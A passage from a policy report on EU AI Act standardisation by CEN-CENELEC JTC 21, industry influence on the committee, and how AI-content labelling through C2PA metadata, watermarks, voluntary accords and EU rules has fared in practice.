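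Nobody had used harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights on this scale before, and some of the Act is hard to standardise. One provision lets providers process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if this is "strictly necessary". James Davenport, who leads one of JTC 21's working groups, explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* that his group did not standardise this provision because it is a permission, not a requirement, there was little earlier work to draw on, and nobody knew how to standardise a phrase like "strictly necessary".

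### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission's request set a deadline of April 2025, according to a timeline in a Council of the EU presentation. That month CEN and CENELEC confirmed that they were behind schedule and would need until 2026 (Kroet 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the same month the high-risk duties were due to take effect. Even if the committee had met that deadline, companies would have had no time to read the standards before they had to comply.

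In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures to speed up the work. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards ready by the end of 2026. The committee also set strict time limits for resolving comments. These measures are sensible, but they favour people who already have the time and experience to take part.

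The delay had several causes. The Commission sent its first request before legislators had agreed on the final Act, so the committee began drafting while the text was still changing. JTC 21 then spent over a year arguing about whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the European standard for quality management, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

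Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies were deliberately delaying the work to keep it at ISO. The report offers no direct evidence of this, and ordinary disagreement is enough to explain the delay. But the delay benefited companies that would have faced the duties in August 2026.

EU legislators adopted an amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as one of its reasons. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

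The case for postponing is that it's unfair to fine companies for missing a requirement that nobody has yet explained, especially small firms, which rely most on standards. The objection is that private committees, in which the regulated companies hold a large share of the seats, affected when the law applied to those companies.

The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate, but the Commission told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance. Independent experts finished the code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, which showed that the EU could work faster. The Commission could probably have produced interim specifications for one or two of the ten areas by August 2026, but hardly for all of them.

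### What JTC 21 has finished

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and had 35 in development. Most of the ones that the Commission asked for were among the drafts. Set against the ten areas in the request, Luxembourg's list looks like this:

| Area the Commission asked for | Standard | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
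| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Drafts |
| Record keeping | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | Draft |
| Robustness | None named separately | Not clear |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

"EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft. The other full standard on the list, EN 18274, covers the competence of professional AI ethicists, which is not one of the ten areas.

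CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, four days after legislators postponed the duties it helps providers meet. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering governance, control throughout a system's life, and documentation. Its reference appeared in the Official Journal that autumn, and the presumption of conformity has applied since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

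So Pellworth can now rely on a standard for its quality management, but it had only drafts on bias in its shortlists, which its applicants would care about most. Quality management was probably the easiest of the ten areas to finish, because it covers how a company should organise its work and ISO/IEC 42001 offered a text to compare it with line by line. A standard on bias or accuracy has to state what to measure and how, which experts disagree about most.

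### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else was in the room or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public pages and found 143 people who appeared to be involved:

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
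| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, including four each for Microsoft and IBM. Huawei also had four.

The sample is missing at least a quarter of the members, going by the Commission's figure of more than 200. It may also overstate the share of consultants, who have much more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias.

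The Commission's position has shifted. In written answers from January 2025, which Corporate Europe Observatory quotes, it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", and called this a natural feature of technical work. A year later it told the Ombudsman about a March 2025 survey by a JTC 21 task group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

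Both figures can be right only if the two counts covered different people or sorted them differently. For example, a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in the survey and a consultant in the campaigners' table. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on an internal platform. However, the task group's chair comes from the trade union confederation, which makes a deliberate bias towards industry unlikely.

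Head counts may matter less than who does the work. A member of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. Another expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. In at least three countries, a Microsoft employee regularly led the national delegation. Delegation heads have to present the position their national committee agreed on, but an experienced person who attends every meeting has a lot of influence over that position.

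Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, conceded that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when those groups do all they can. He also pointed out that his committee had published a progress table, which was highly unusual. The Commission makes the stronger argument that companies will be the main users of the standards and know how the systems work. It adds that AI providers could not take part at all if the EU applied the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups.

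The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best available test of whether corporate influence decided the outcome. According to an expert active in both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt the ISO standard. A Microsoft employee had edited it at ISO and was also the editor of the European project. The companies did not succeed. The Commission ruled that the ISO standard was unsuitable for Article 17 because it treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

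Consumer and small-business groups also had some influence. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded organisations, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the text from the beginning and welcomed the final version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). So companies appear to have slowed and shaped this standard without controlling it, mainly because the Commission could refuse it. The Commission has yet to decide whether to accept most of the harder standards.

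The secrecy is harder to defend. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before it approves them. But the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The Commission says it cannot release drafts and minutes because that would harm the bodies' commercial interests. It also says the public's right to read harmonised standards begins only when the Official Journal cites them. Publishing each expert's employer would reveal no drafts and would have settled the argument about numbers.

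Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* go further, proposing a second track for digital laws in which the Commission would preside over the drafting. That would fix the accountability problem, but the Commission would need many more technical staff.

### The standards summit in Seoul

ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union organised the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, a separate event from the AI summit held there in 2024. More than 300 people from 65 countries were due to attend, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

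ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025) lists the four commitments the three organisations made in the statement. Two of these are to consider how AI affects society when they develop standards, and to understand better how standards and human rights affect each other. Both bear directly on the problem with ISO/IEC 42001, where the international definition of risk did not fit the AI Act, a law about people's rights.

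ISO's announcement is timed 09:00 on the opening day, so the organisers had evidently written the statement before the discussions began, as governments do with their summit declarations. The statement sets no deadlines, and an organisation can say that its understanding has deepened without changing a single clause of its standards. It is "impossible to tell" whether the organisers have followed through. A revised definition of risk in SC 42's standards would be a fair sign of progress. The organisers' own committee could make that revision, although the summit had no power to.

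### Speed, checking and the cost of ignoring a standard

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | European standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Published December 2023; large developers had certificates about a year later | First standard 38 months after the request, and 15 months after the original deadline |
| Who checks a company | Private auditors whom it pays, every year | Usually the company itself; regulators can ask for evidence |
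| Cost of ignoring it | No certificate, and perhaps fewer customers | Nothing, if the company can show compliance another way |
| Cost of breaking the law behind it | There is no such law | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, once the duties apply |

CEN and CENELEC accepted a task with a deadline, so their follow-through can be judged. They missed the first deadline for EN 18286 but met the second, in August 2026. The drafts on Luxembourg's list in July were even later.

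ISO and IEC were quicker partly because they had less to settle. A committee needs much less time to agree that a company should write down its tests than to agree which test results are good enough for a court to accept. The European standards will have more force once complete, but companies could use the ISO standard from the start, and some customers were already asking for it.

Pellworth currently has more to lose from failing an ISO audit than from ignoring the European standards. A large client could cancel its contract next month if the certificate lapses, but no regulator can fine the company over its high-risk duties before December 2027. Once those duties take effect, ignoring the standards will become the greater risk if national regulators have enough staff to ask for evidence of compliance.

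## Labelling AI-made content: one norm in all three kinds of venue

The Seoul commitments and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in both subject and venue, so it is hard to tell which difference explains their different records. A fairer comparison is possible with the norm that people should be able to find out whether an image, recording or video came from an AI system, because it has come up in almost every kind of venue. An industry consortium wrote a technical format for it, and camera and phone makers built that format into products. Companies pledged to support the norm at the White House and at a security conference in Munich, and the EU has made part of it law.

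*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, evaluates three methods. Signed provenance attaches a tamper-evident record to a file, and watermarking hides a signal in the content itself. Fingerprinting leaves the file unchanged. The developer stores a short code calculated from each item and compares suspicious files with the stored codes. Nearly all the promises concern signed provenance and watermarking.

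### Signed metadata

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. The main format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and users see it under the name Content Credentials. Suppose an illustrator asks an AI tool for a picture of a flooded street:

1. The tool writes "assertions", which are labelled statements about the file. C2PA requires at least one about actions, recording for example that the tool created the picture from nothing.
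2. The tool calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file.
3. It bundles the assertions and the hash into a record called a manifest and signs it with a secret key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
4. The illustrator crops the picture in an editing program that supports the format. The program adds a manifest of its own and keeps the first.
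5. A reader's software checks the signature and certificate, then the assertions, and shows the reader the result.

A valid manifest proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture is genuine. In September 2025 Nikon had to revoke the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got the camera to sign an image it had not captured.

Removing a manifest takes no skill, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many platforms discard metadata when they compress an upload. A picture without Content Credentials could therefore be a genuine photograph or an AI image that someone has sent through a messaging app. C2PA's white paper (2025) explains that the coalition's specifications define how software creates and verifies the credentials, but not how companies put them into practice. A platform can belong to the coalition without showing the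 credentials to its users.

### Watermarks

An image generator adds a watermark by slightly changing pixel values in a pattern that software can detect but people can't see. Google's SynthID is the best-known system. Because the watermark is part of the picture, it normally survives a screenshot.

Text has no pixels, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. A common scheme uses a secret key to split the possible next words into a green half and a red half for each word, and nudges the model towards green. Someone who doesn't know the key will use green words about half the time. Suppose the nudge raises that to 60%. In 400 words the detector finds about 240 green ones instead of 200, and fewer than one human text in 20,000 would score that high by chance. In 100 words it finds 60 instead of 50, and about one human text in 35 would score that high, so short texts are very hard to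 watermark reliably.

| | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Lost | Usually survives |
| Platform compresses the upload | Lost unless the platform keeps it | Usually survives |
| Heavy editing or rewriting | Survives if each program supports the format | May fade or disappear |
| Who can check it | Anyone with free software | Usually only people with the developer's detector |

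The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that people can remove, forge or degrade both kinds of signal with fairly simple processing. Someone running a downloaded open-weight model can often switch the marking off. Labels are therefore much better at informing people about ordinary AI content than at catching a skilled forger.

### From a consortium to cameras and phones

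Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which verifies photographs, founded C2PA in February 2021, according to AgentWiki. Later members include Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony. The specification had reached version 2.3 by January 2026 (C2PA, 2026).

Formal standardisation came years after companies adopted the format, much as it did with PDF. ISO has circulated the format as a draft, and the information science association ASIS&T included corrections to the references in its comments, *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*. The European Broadcasting Union expected ISO approval in 2025 or 2026 (EBU, 2025). Approval would help government buyers who prefer formal standards.

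Manufacturers introduced the format more often at their own product launches than at trade shows. Leica released the first camera with built-in Content Credentials in October 2023. Samsung added them to AI-edited pictures on its Galaxy S25 phones in January 2025, and Google's Pixel 10 began signing ordinary photographs that August. Because these features came with the devices, there was little room for a broken promise. Leica's and Google's credentials also help photographers show that a picture is *not* AI-made, which gives news organisations a reason to buy the devices. But a phone maker cannot make a social network display the credentials.

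### The Munich accord

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, technology companies announced an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Twenty companies signed at first, and 27 eventually did. *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers realistic fakes of candidates and officials and false information about how to vote. It sets out seven goals and eight steps "through 2024".

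The promise on labelling is weak. Signatories would be "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic content from their models, and the text names C2PA and SynthID as examples. The promise excludes models meant for research or mainly for business customers. According to PBS, the vagueness probably helped attract such a varied group of companies. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told PBS that the language was weaker than one might have expected, but that companies had an interest in preventing their tools from being used for election fraud.

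The accord also came late, a week after Meta, OpenAI and Google announced plans to label AI content with C2PA's standards, according to Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation*. Adobe's entry in the signatories' own report, the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, opens with the company's role in founding C2PA, three years before Munich.

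*Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, followed up a year later. It drew on signatories' replies to Senator Mark Warner, their reports on the accord's website, and their replies to the Brennan Center's own questions. About 85% of the signatories answered the senator, but fewer than half reported to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Six (ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok) responded all three times. On average, a response addressed about two-thirds of the eight steps.

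The Brennan Center took the companies at their word because the accord provided no audit and no agreed measures. X said that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific action. The Brennan Center rated many of the steps as only partly met. Outsiders could not check even the fuller answers, so it is impossible to tell whether most signatories kept their promises. The center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed a major election result, but this doesn't show that the accord worked, since nobody knows how many fakes there would have been without it. The only penalty for companies that reported nothing was a poor mark in the center's table.

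The summit texts added even less, and none of them gives a method or a date for labelling. The Seoul commitments mention labelling only in their introduction, which repeats the White House promises. The Bletchley Declaration mentions the risk from deceptive content, and the Paris signatories promised to address "information integrity".

### What happened to the labels on social media

Outsiders can test this norm without the companies' help by making AI images, uploading them and checking whether a label appears.

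The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight major platforms in autumn 2025. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-made, in a description that viewers had to open, and all eight platforms stripped the digital marker from the file (AI Incident Database). The test used a single clip, so it is weak evidence of how often labels fail.

Two larger tests came from Indicator, a publication about digital deception. In the first, in October 2025, it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. Only 169 posts (33%) were labelled. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, and Google and Meta often missed content from their own generators.

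In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved. The figures probably still overstate how well the system works, because the test used tools from three companies that had promised to mark their output. Content from tools that add no mark would be labelled less often.

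Part of the problem is that the companies write the information in different places. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, says Meta AI uses an older IPTC field, while OpenAI and Google use C2PA manifests. Instagram recognised some of Meta's images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA's credentials to these images, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee. Another reason, Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator, is that many platforms read the C2PA data but use it only internally.

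Modest failures at each step also add up. Suppose generators mark 90% of AI images, platforms preserve the mark on 80% of those, and they display a label on 70% of the images that keep it. Only about half of all the AI images end up labelled, even though each step succeeds for most of the images that reach it.

These results look very different from the White House scores. Wang and colleagues found that labelling was the best-kept of the eight promises, with an average score of 83.9% among the eight companies that had sound or image models. Six of those eight sat on C2PA's steering committee. But Wang and colleagues gave points for published documents showing that a company had marking tools, while Indicator checked what users saw. The White House promise also mainly covered the generators. Both findings can therefore be true, with companies mostly building the marking tools they had promised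 and platforms, some owned by the same companies, often failing to use the marks.

### The EU's marking rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the labelling duty between providers and deployers. Providers of generative AI must mark the text, images, audio and video their systems produce so that software can detect that it is AI-made. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

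| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking by systems new to the market; labelling by deployers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems that were already on the market |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories of the code must make their watermark detection work together |

The first two dates come from law and the third from a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says six independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2025 with more than 187 participants. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026. The drafting group was faster than JTC 21 partly because it had one narrow subject and could build on C2PA's work.

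According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's guide, providers who sign must normally use two layers of marking, because no single method is reliable enough. The metadata must carry a signature and a time stamp. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Providers must also offer a detector, normally free of charge. By February 2027, people should be able to check an image without trying each company's detector. Signatories could, for example, build a shared detector or embed a public "signpost" that shows which detector to use.

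By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 103 of them as providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models a year earlier, which suggests that it found this one much easier to accept. The company presents signing as a continuation of the labelling approach it announced in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026). Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, TikTok and xAI are not on the list. They must still obey the Act, but have to show compliance in their own way.

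The law has already changed what companies do with text. Anthropic signed the code and started marking Claude's output worldwide in August (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*). In October OpenAI said it would watermark text and code generated in the EU (Bonk (2026), *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*). The Wall Street Journal had reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had built a text watermark but held it back, partly because a survey suggested that many users would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and its rivals did not. A rule that covers all the rivals removes most of that worry, at least in Europe.

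Compliance with the detector requirement was poor at first. In August 2026 Indicator looked for public detectors from 13 AI providers and found none for seven of them. Only one of the detectors it found recognised every image from its own company's generator. Some of those providers may have relied on the grace period for older systems, which ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), but regulators have had only days to act on the older systems.

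Article 50 does not oblige a social network that only hosts other people's uploads to keep a marker or show a label, because the network is neither the provider nor the deployer of the AI that made the content. Labelling by platforms, the weakest link in Indicator's tests, therefore remains mostly voluntary in Europe. An amendment to California's AI Transparency Act, passed in October 2025, goes further. From January 2027 it is due to require large platforms to show users the provenance data they find in uploads and to bar them from knowingly stripping it. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and its rules also cover platforms.

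### Which venue deserves the credit

C2PA deserves most of the credit for signed metadata. Without a common format, each company would probably have invented its own, and Meta's use of a different field shows how easily labels disappear when that happens. Product launches spread the format to cameras and phones. Munich deserves little credit, since the leading companies had announced their plans before it. It may have brought in a few companies that had promised nothing, such as X, but X then did little more than give Senator Warner a vague answer. The summits repeated a promise that companies had already made.

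The law made text watermarks more common and required public detectors. Google had voluntarily watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, but Anthropic and OpenAI announced their text watermarks only once the EU rules applied. The law would have been much harder to write without the consortium. The drafters could ask for signed metadata in June 2026 because companies had spent five years working out how to produce it.

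Marking content was an easy promise to keep because it only adds a feature. A company can put a manifest in every image without delaying a launch or refusing a customer, whereas keeping the Seoul promise to stop could mean giving up a product. Some companies also had a commercial reason to mark content. Adobe, for example, markets its tools to professionals who want to prove where their work came from. Most of the first White House signatories had either begun the work or could copy it from a coalition they could join.

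An AI agent that ignores the connection rules stops working, so its developer soon finds out. But a picture that loses its label looks the same as before, and users can't complain about a label they never saw. Platforms therefore feel almost no pressure to display labels reliably unless someone runs an audit or a regulator asks. Brendan Quinn, who manages IPTC, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

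He is probably too hard on the platforms about the technology. They must handle old files, conflicting fields and photographs that someone has only retouched with AI, and labelling those photographs "AI-made" would also mislead people. But LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled two-thirds of the test posts and Instagram one in seven, and technical difficulty alone can't explain a gap that wide between companies handling the same files.
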